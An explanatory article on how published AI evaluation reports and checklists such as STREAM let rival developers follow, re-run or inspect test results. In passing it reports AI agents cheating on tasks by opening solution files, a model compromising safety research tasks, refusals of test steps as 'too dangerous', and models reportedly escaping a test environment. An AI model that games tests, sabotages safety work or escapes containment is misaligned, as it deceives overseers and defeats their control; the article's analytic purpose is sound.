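# What Published AI Evaluations Let Other Developers See and Check

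## The documents, the readers and three ways of checking

Companies that develop large AI models test them and publish some of the results. In these tests, which the industry calls evaluations, a tester gives a model a task and scores what it does according to a rule. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as solve a physics problem or break into a simulated network. Others measure what it tends to do, such as refuse a dangerous request or mislead a user. The results appear in documents that sometimes run to hundreds of pages, and customers, regulators and academic researchers read them.

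Rival developers also read published evaluations. Because they have their own models and test teams, they can probably use a published test, or notice that a number looks wrong, more easily than most readers. How much they can do depends on how the result was produced and how much of that process the evaluation describes.

### From a question to a printed score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the usual terms. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a grader scores it. The transcript is the full record of what the model received, wrote and did during the trial. The harness is the software that gives the model its task, tools and limits, and collects its answers. Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line and work in a loop until they finish or run out of budget.

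In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe one agent evaluation in enough detail for a reader to follow most of its stages. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They wanted to know how good a model is at cybersecurity work, so they chose Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) of 40 professional-level puzzles in which an agent attacks a system to find a hidden string, the flag. That choice limits what the score can mean, because these puzzles are only a stand-in for real attacks.

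*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to write down what a benchmark is meant to measure before they run it, and to watch for two faults. The benchmark may be saturated, meaning that strong models all score too high for it to separate them. It may also be contaminated, meaning that a model met the questions or answers during training and scores higher than it would on unseen material.

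The test environment comes next. It consists of the computers, networks and simulated targets that the model works with. Dubois and colleagues ran their agents in an isolated software container with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and gave them a command line and a Python interpreter. They told the agents that the tasks concerned cybersecurity, but not that this was an evaluation. Such details can change a score substantially. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from earlier studies in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In other cases, agents found the flags for security puzzles in online blogs.

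Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. In the Cybench test, the agents could reason before acting, use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) on each attempt, and submit as many flags as they liked. A tester who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may only have fitted the prompt to the questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which testers should not look at until tuning is over, for the final score. The tester must also decide whether to leave on the safeguards, which are the filters and monitors around a model. Testing without safeguards comes closer to showing what the model could do, while testing with them is closer to what customers get.

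The tester then runs the test. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 tasks ten times each, for 400 attempts. Repetition matters because a model's output varies between trials, even at settings that should remove the randomness. The same model can also perform worse through one hosting provider than through another. To catch a degraded copy, evaluators following NAAIMES should compare their early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate large gaps. Other testers can therefore use a published score to check their own results, and an error in it can mislead them.

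Code, another AI model or a person may score the attempts. Scoring was simple on Cybench because the agent either submitted the right flag or did not. But after every attempt is scored, the tester still has to choose which number to report as the main result. If a model succeeds on a task three times in four, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of at least one success in three attempts (written pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding on all three (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the stricter measure for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

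Before writing up an evaluation, the tester chooses what to report. Dubois and colleagues excluded empty and incomplete runs, which is routine. A developer makes larger choices about which version of the model to report on, which benchmarks to include, and which of the many configurations from the elicitation stage to present. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep a record of the settings they discarded, because a reader who sees only the best configuration cannot know how many others were tried.

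The write-up compresses all this into a few paragraphs, a chart or one row of a table. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into three parts: setting objectives, running the test, and analysis and reporting. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers chemical and biological tests, try to specify what the write-up must include.

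### Who writes what, and when

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it holds about tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model report (model card, system card) | The developer | At release, sometimes with later corrections | Results for one model or family on many evaluations, with short accounts of method |
| Benchmark paper | Whoever built the test: academics, a company, an institute | Usually once, often before the models it will later measure | The tasks or samples of them, the scoring rule, first scores |
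| Risk report | The developer | At intervals, with updates for much more capable models | The argument from test results to an overall level of risk |
| Outside evaluator's report | An organisation other than the developer | Around release or later | Its own tests, often with access that the developer granted |
| Incident report | The developer, an affected party or an outside investigator | After something went wrong with a model or a test | The course of events, the causes, the repairs |

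*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed accompanying a trained model with a model card, a one- or two-page record that includes the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. The intended readers included other model developers, who could compare results and make decisions about training their own systems.

The format has since grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, runs past 300 pages. Within two days of publication, Anthropic corrected, among other things, the reported setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort". A rival who relied on the first version would have copied the wrong setting.

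The names of these documents are also used loosely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats "model card" and "system card" as two names for a model report. The AI Research Center, in its commentary *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, finds that companies use "system card" for different things: OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a product that routes requests among several models, while Anthropic's cards cover a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it.

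Risk reports are one step further removed from individual tests. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on the safety of its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling severe risks from those models. When it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those covered in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, contains such a discussion, so a reader needs both the card and the Risk Report to see the whole argument.

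Developers often publish outside evaluators' findings in their own reports. The Mythos 5 card has sections on testing by UK AISI and by Andon Labs, and it draws on work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A developer's summary may not match the evaluator's current report. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information.

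Incident reports became more important in 2026, after OpenAI models reportedly escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* links this event to new calls for better testing.

### What a rival may want from a report

NIST's examples of people who use evaluation reports were business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators, whose aims differ from a competitor's.

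A developer may want to copy a method, such as a rival's test for deception, and use it on its own model. For that it needs the tasks or a recipe for making them, the prompts, the harness and the grader's instructions much more than it needs the score. An account of what went wrong along the way would also help.

Testing a claim takes different information. If a company announces that its model is the best at fixing software bugs, a competitor will want to know which version ran, through which provider, with how much reasoning, how many attempts it made per task and how the results were averaged. The competitor also needs access to that model, which it wouldn't need just to copy the test method. Claims that compare models are harder to check because the numbers may come from several test teams. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that its figures for other companies' models generally come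 from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the evaluations itself.

The competitor may instead want to judge whether a rival keeps its safety commitments. For that it needs the text of the commitment, the threshold, the date of each test relative to release, and the reasoning that led from results to decision. For example, Anthropic reports that it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check for harmful behaviour by the model itself) before it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on February 24, 2026. It also concluded that the model does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, which it describes as compressing two years of progress into one. A competitor can compare these statements with the published policy without seeing any prompts. But it cannot derive the conclusion about the threshold from the scores,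 because that conclusion is a judgement, which Anthropic held with less confidence than for any earlier model.

A report can therefore serve one of these aims and fail the others. For example, a report with complete test code but no dates or thresholds would be very useful to an engineer but of little use to someone checking a safety promise.

### Reading, re-running and inspecting the records

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "The model solved 14 of 20 tasks." Another developer can check this claim by reading the document for consistency, re-running the test, or inspecting the original records.

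Reading takes only time. Fourteen of 20 tasks is 70%, so a score of 72% in a chart elsewhere in the report needs explaining, because no whole number of tasks out of 20 makes 72%. Perhaps the chart averages several trials per task or shows a different version of the model. The reader can also work out how precise the score is. If the 20 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to about 85%, so 14 of 20 is poor evidence that the model beats a rival that scores 60%. But even close reading will miss an error that the developer repeated consistently throughout the report.

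To re-run the test, the rival needs the tasks, the harness or a good imitation of it, the settings, and access to the same model. If it gets 11 instead of 14, that doesn't yet refute the published result. When a model has a 70% chance of passing each task, two runs of the same test will differ by three or more tasks nearly four times in ten. More trials would reduce the uncertainty. If the gap remains, the published claim may be false, or the rival may have used a different prompt or provider.

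Access can be the harder problem. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. When those safeguards detect cybersecurity work in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. A competitor that re-ran the Mythos 5 cyber tests on the public product would largely be measuring the safeguards and Opus 4.8. It could run the same tasks on its own model to learn whether the method works elsewhere, but it would learn nothing about the original result.

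Inspecting the original records means opening the transcripts, the grader's decisions and the settings behind the score. They might show that in two of the 14 successes the model opened a solution file that someone had left in the environment. Of the six failures, three might be refusals and one a correct answer that the grader rejected. The number of tasks properly solved would fall only to 13, but just two tasks would count as failures, and the other five (the two shortcuts and the three refusals) would not show whether the model can do them. A re-run on the same harness might well return 14 again, with the same faults.

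Real audits have found the same kinds of fault. Dubois and colleagues got an unexpectedly low Cybench score, and when they read a sample of the transcripts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. Refusals had probably lowered the score, but they could not use a keyword search to establish by how much, because the models worded their refusals in too many different ways.

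Kirgis and colleagues examined records of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents with simulated passengers, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that models passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that they had passed less than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five. Kirgis and colleagues had developed their search criteria partly from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing such tasks was bound to raise the average somewhat. Better evidence that the tasks were faulty is that they checked the faults by hand and that another team had already found many of them.

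Software can do some of this work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites PostTrainBench, a benchmark whose builders used an AI model to look for cheating. The model raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents. Such models also make mistakes, so people have to check a sample of their results.

Whoever ran the test usually holds the records. Some public leaderboards, including those for the coding benchmarks SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release them. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the records of their internal evaluations by default. They expect objections about contamination, trade secrets and privacy, and propose to address these with anonymised transcripts and restricted access for independent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise reserves "deep, secure access" to non-public information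 for third-party auditors. Neither arrangement would by itself give a competitor access.

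## What a report must say for another developer to follow the test

A rival developer that cannot read the transcripts has to rely on the written report, and it can learn very little from a score alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what else the report should contain. Eight researchers, most of them from METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and GovAI (an AI policy institute), wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories. A report can earn half a point on each criterion for meeting a minimum and a full point for giving more detail.

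| Category | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would count as evidence for or against it, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
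| Performance | 3 | Summary scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How people did on the same test and under what conditions, or why nobody took it and what to compare the score with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

Not all 28 apply to every test, since some concern human graders and others AI graders.

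STREAM requires the information to appear in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper. It can withhold hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them. Other developers then know that a competent body has reviewed the details, but they still can't copy or check the method. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test.

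### What the test is supposed to show

A test of chemical or biological knowledge stands in for one part of a possible attack. The report should name the people who might carry out the attack, the kind of misuse, and the ability that the AI model would contribute. STREAM gives the example of an invented company that worries about a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for many such groups, so a test of troubleshooting experiments is relevant. The same high score would mean much less if the company were worried about trained virologists, who can already do the troubleshooting. Another developer that sees only the score can't tell which threat it is relevant to, or whether its own model needs the same test.

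The report should also give the scores that would count as evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. In the invented example, science undergraduates score 60%, and a model that scored less would almost certainly lack expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Without this explanation, a reader might take 65% for proof of a dangerous ability. It also matters when the developer chose the threshold, because a score of 58% is much less reassuring if the developer settled on 60% after seeing it.

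A sample question often explains a test better than a description does. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, includes a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that this label doesn't show whether the questions call for facts or for planning, or whether a broad summary is enough for a correct answer. Publishing one question reveals little of a private test, and under STREAM the developer may black out the dangerous parts. The developer should also say whether the sample is typical, because an unusually easy question would mislead readers.

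### How answers turn into a score

The answer format alone can hide a difference between two models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has questions about problems in laboratory protocols. In its report on o3, a model from April 2025, OpenAI used a version of the test in which each question has a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier OpenAI model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

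Guessing accounts for part of the difference in difficulty. A random guess succeeds 20% of the time when exactly one of five options is correct, but only about 3% of the time when any combination might be correct, because there are 31 non-empty combinations. 59% may also be the highest achievable score on the easier version, for example if many of the remaining questions are faulty.

But the two pairs of scores don't isolate the effect of the format, because OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may have used other prompts and settings. A competitor could easily compare the wrong scores. If its own model scored 44% on the recommended version and it compared this with o3's published 59%, it would conclude that its model was far behind when the two were level. OpenAI could hardly have warned against this, since SecureBio published its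 recommended method only after the o3 report. But OpenAI did state which format it had used, which lets readers reconcile the figures now.

The reader also needs to know the number of questions. A gap between 44% and 35% would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only on a test of about 225 questions or more, assuming each model answered every question once and the two sets of results were independent. A developer that runs only part of a longer test should say how it chose that part, because a score on only the hardest questions can't be usefully compared with anyone else's.

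How the tester scores cheating can matter far more than the answer format. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight properly, cheats on six and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the tester excludes the attempts with cheating, it is 8 out of 14, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The model completes these tasks less than half the time only if cheating counts as failure. When success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, a difference this large can greatly change the estimated horizon.

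Each rule is defensible but has a weakness. Counting a shortcut as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding these attempts assumes that the model cheats about equally on tasks it can and cannot solve, but it may well cheat most when it is stuck. A competitor can use the result without deciding which rule is best, but it needs to know which one produced the number. Otherwise, it could compare its own model with a figure for Sol that is about 24 times too high or too low.

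When answers are free text, the score also depends on the graders. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the report should state who wrote the answer key, what their qualifications were, whether anyone else checked it, and what happened to disputed questions. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the developer drops five questions because two independent experts disagreed about the answers. Dropping them is sensible, but unless the report mentions it, readers can't tell that the test has changed or consider whether it has become easier.

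If people graded the answers, the report should state how many graders there were, what expertise they had, whether they knew that a model had written the answers, and how often they agreed. Frequent disagreement may mean that the instructions were vague or that experts in the field hold different views. Either way, other graders might have produced a different score.

If an AI model graded the answers, the report should name it, describe any changes made to it, include an example of its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with human grades. Some AI graders recognise answers from models in their own family and score them more generously. A rival would therefore want to know whether the developer used one of its own models to grade another, especially if the report compares the graded model with the rival's.

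### Which model, and how hard the tester tried

Developers often test several versions of a model before release. The report should state whether the tested version is the one customers get and, if it isn't, estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. An early version may be considerably weaker, and a competitor that doesn't know this could take its low score as evidence about the untested product.

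The report should also say which safeguards were active, whether the testers tried to get around them, and how many questions the model refused. Refusals can hide a model's abilities, as they probably did in the Cybench test. Testing a version without safeguards doesn't fully solve this, because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable. In two tests in one of OpenAI's reports, the version with safeguards scored higher. Results from either version alone may therefore lead readers to underestimate the model.

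The developer's description of the elicitation should at least outline the prompts, the sampling method, the tools available to the model, and any scaffolding (software that organises the model's work on a task). For full credit under STREAM, the developer should also give examples of the prompts where possible, the limits on time or tokens, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. If the developer gave the model extra training for the test, it should describe the data.

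STREAM's invented results illustrate why a report must state the scaffolding, computing budget and number of attempts behind a score. The model averages 47.3% over five runs under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% with that scaffolding, a larger computing budget and the best of five attempts. Elsewhere, STREAM gives an invented average of 62% for human experts. If both sets of numbers came from the same test, the model would score well below the experts or slightly above them, depending on which result the developer reported.

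The highest figure also needs care because of how the answers are chosen. In STREAM's example of best-of-five sampling, the tester generates five answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't do this, and the experts had only one try. The figure is still a useful indication of what the model might do with better tools, but it isn't comparable with the average score of a competitor's model.

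Some of the most useful information is about the testers' effort, because another developer can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacked the ability or the testers gave up early. STREAM's sample text reports that six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks, and it describes how they read transcripts for spurious failures before the main test. Another developer is well placed to judge effort from these details because its own teams do the same work.

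### Statistics and comparisons

A developer usually has many attempts to summarise and should explain why it reports the average, the best result or another figure. The average describes typical behaviour, but for dangerous knowledge the best result can matter more, since a single correct set of instructions might be enough to cause harm. The report should also give the number of runs and a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty. Without these, a reader can't distinguish a small lead from noise.

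Results under other conditions help to explain the main result. If a model scores much higher with web search than without it, the information may be coming more from the web than from the model's training. Reporting these results also makes it harder for a developer to show only the most flattering set-up. A developer that tested only one set-up should say so and explain why.

Readers need something to compare even a precise score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model from 2025, compared its chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the new model was better, but not how it compared with human experts. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and his co-authors added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly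 matched them on the other three.

The repaired chart has its own flaw, acknowledged in its caption. The experts took the harder version of the virology test, with several correct answers per question, while Gemini took the version with one. The comparison therefore makes Gemini look better than it should. Anyone who borrows a human baseline from another paper can make the same mistake, which is a good argument for STREAM's rule that the developer must put the baseline in its own report and describe any differences between the two tests.

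The report should also say how many people took the test, how the developer recruited them, how much time they had, what they could look up, and what they earned. In STREAM's invented example, 15 experts have eight hours and internet access but no AI tools, and earn $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores. Tired or poorly paid experts would do worse, which would make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

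Sometimes a human baseline isn't practical, because it would cost too much or break the law, or because models passed human level on the test long ago. The developer can then ask experts to set a threshold, or compare the model with other models. STREAM warns that such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in capability, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last even as models approach a dangerous level.

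### From scores to a conclusion

For the last category, the developer must state its conclusion about the model's risk and how that affected its decisions, such as which safeguards to add. For full credit, it must explain how much each test contributed and mention important evidence from elsewhere. Otherwise another developer may spend weeks copying a benchmark that barely influenced the decision.

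The developer should also say which results would have changed its conclusion. STREAM gives an example in which a company tells the British and American government AI institutes, before testing, that any three of five listed results would put the model in a higher risk tier. The five include scoring above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks and testers getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A competitor could then count the results for itself. Without such a rule, it can't tell whether any result would have changed the conclusion.

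Under three more criteria, the developer should first predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. This helps other developers judge how long the conclusion is likely to hold. It should also say how long its safety teams had to consider the results before release, because a few hours would leave little time to reconsider them. Finally, it should report any notable uncertainty or disagreement about the results. A developer can easily meet the minimum for this last criterion by writing that no notable disagreements arose, which no outside reader could check.

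### Who ran the test, and with what access

STREAM covers little about the people and organisations behind a test, apart from the grading and the human baseline. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards to record this information. According to the summary in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a card would describe the evaluator's resources, such as computing infrastructure and access to data, and any independent review, including peer review and audit trails. STREAM's survey of earlier work also covers the Foundation Model Transparency Report, a 2024 proposal for developers to publish prompting methods, training methods and code alongside the findings of internal and outside evaluators. Under the 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist, people who build tests of agents should disclose a benchmark's known limitations, what they did about them, and how readers should interpret the results.

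A report should state what access an outside evaluator had, because the evaluator's name can make a result look better supported than it is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) prevent this by opening *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with such a statement. They reviewed the section for METR on October 20, 2026, working solely from Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

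The statement was especially useful because Anthropic had announced five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was starting to give a METR team "employee-like access". The reviewers did not have this access, because METR had agreed to the review before the announcement and on different terms, but a competitor that read both documents could easily have assumed that they did. Without that access, the reviewers judged Anthropic's written argument, so their review can't show a competitor whether the underlying test records support it.

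Anthropic also thinks outside evaluators need, among other things, expertise in how evaluations go wrong and independence from the company, which includes holding no equity in it. Readers can judge such ties only if the report discloses them. The report should also disclose any right the developer had to veto publication, even if the developer never used it, because an evaluator that knows about the veto may write more cautiously.

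### Tests of how a model behaves

STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, while Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on tests of what a model tends to do, particularly whether it tends to cause or contribute to harm. In these tests, the evaluator has to decide whether the model handled a given request correctly. A report on such a test therefore needs to define correct handling, which is often harder than writing an answer key for a virology question.

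Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic objects to scoring conversations about suicide and self-harm by refusals alone. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score without supporting a person in crisis or directing them to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A reader who has only the first number can't tell a careful model from one that refuses nearly everything. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million research programme, gives similar advice and tells evaluators to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

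A report must include more details when a test uses long conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a case from Anthropic's post in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own, so the grader has to consider the whole conversation. Anthropic uses an AI model to play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. If the tested model gives an inappropriate reply at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

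Under that rule, the length of the conversation affects the score. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, independently of the other turns. It will fail about 14% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.97⁵) and about 26% of ten-turn ones. Another developer that used ten turns instead of five could find nearly twice the failure rate in an equally safe model, so the report must give the number of turns. It must also include the name of the model that played the user and the instructions that model had, since a more persistent user would probably draw out more bad replies.

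Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A developer might report that its new model gives fewer harmful answers than the old one and credit its new safety training. But two models usually differ in many ways. To support this claim, the developer would have to compare versions that differ only in that training, and say in the report that it did so. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends a habit from scientific journal clubs, where readers first establish what the researchers measured and then ask what claims the measurement supports. A test made up of single questions, for example, supports claims about a model's first reply but provides little evidence about its fifth.

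According to Ryan, Anthropic's three priorities are to define what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Anthropic also wants developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Much of this agrees with STREAM, although STREAM's criteria are more specific about what developers must write down.

Both sets of advice may require too little information about AI graders. Anthropic notes, according to Business Standard, that an AI grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. STREAM gives full credit to a report that states a single figure for agreement between the AI grader and people, and how much of the test the comparison covered. Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, the grader will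 flag 6.4% of them all. If 1% are harmful, it will flag 2.9%. The grader agrees with human experts about 98% of the time in both cases, but the first model gives five times as many harmful answers and its reported rate is only a little over twice as high. Another developer could correct for this if the report gave the two error rates separately.

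## How much published reports disclose

Since 2025, several research teams have measured how much of this information developers publish. An early study used the STREAM checklist to assess three reports from spring 2025. Its results now describe past practice, but they show in unusual detail how much disclosure can vary within a single report.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored the chemical and biological benchmarks in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM's 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test. For each criterion, they took the best score of any test in any report. By that measure, the companies together fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other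 seven.

This best case combines the strengths of three companies, and every actual report fell well short of it. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. A competitor that looked only at the best-documented test in a report would overestimate how much it could learn about the other tests.

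Some of the missing details would have been easy to include, because another company had already reported the same kind of detail. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison.

Some of the seven unmet criteria were among the most useful to another developer. No report included a sample question or a full account of the elicitation, and none stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but Reed and his co-authors wanted it to explain how results on several benchmarks would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

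Two of the three authors scored most of the tests independently, but only one initially scored the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. They chose companies with comparatively detailed reports because some others had published nothing, or too little to score, on their flagship models. The results therefore probably make the industry of 2025 look more open than it was.

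### What newer reports add

Audits of 2026 reports have used other checklists, so progress since then is hard to measure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers the latest system cards and published research from the same three companies, but only what they disclose about chain-of-thought monitoring. Such monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of misbehaviour. The audit scores the companies on five indicators of disclosure.

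OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI reported more such results for GPT-6 Astra, including a notable decline in how well its reasoning could be monitored. Google DeepMind published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic reports on similar properties but defines and measures them differently, so a competitor still can't directly compare the three companies' figures. Two of the audit's authors assigned its scores. They consulted outside researchers but did not measure how often independent scorers would agree.

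Reports can also omit basic facts about a test, such as which version of the model was tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes OpenAI's forty-page system card for its 2025 model GPT-5 as among the most extensive documents in its sample. The card identifies the tested models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for model families. OpenAI's API offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which version produced the safety scores. A competitor that got a different score couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the tests differed.

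Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, which Anthropic could in principle describe more fully. Others depend on large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface doesn't offer. A rich competitor could probably match the budgets, but a fuller description wouldn't give it access to the settings.

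Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It rated Anthropic above both for information about competitors' models and about contamination, but criticised it for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Both findings can be true if Anthropic used to disclose much more than the others and has since cut back.

Simula's strongest criticism is of how Anthropic presented its results. In tests by UK AISI, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula adds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and that the handling of self-harm risks had declined. Anthropic disclosed these results, but under what Simula considers a reassuring headline. Simula also noted comparable declines reported in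 OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A checklist that covers only whether a result appears would give both companies credit. The presentation matters less to a competitor that reads the whole card than to someone who reads only the summary.

Simula also complained that Anthropic had added a background measure that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks and had not explicitly told users. This complaint matters more to a competitor, which could test the model without knowing about the measure and mistake the reduced performance for a real limit on the model's ability.

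Simula's summary gives examples and judgements but no scores. It is reasonable evidence that these gaps exist, but weak evidence for ranking the three companies.

At least one of the gaps from 2025 seems to have persisted. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, reviews Anthropic's card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The card has many figures from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. For example, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

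thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below its second threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what higher numbers would have crossed it. This is one commentator's reading of one card, though the complaint closely matches one of the seven criteria that no company met in 2025.

### How many claims a reader can check

Two papers from 2026 scored individual claims. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers and found that a reader could check 21% of them, or about 13, using only the information released with each claim. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the evaluation required.

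The study is a proof of concept with a small sample. If the 61 claims were a random selection, the 95% confidence interval would be about 13% to 33%. Chaudhury scored fewer than four claims per document on average, but a long system card contains many more. Precise benchmark scores are probably easier to check than general statements about safety, so a different selection from the same documents could have given a very different percentage.

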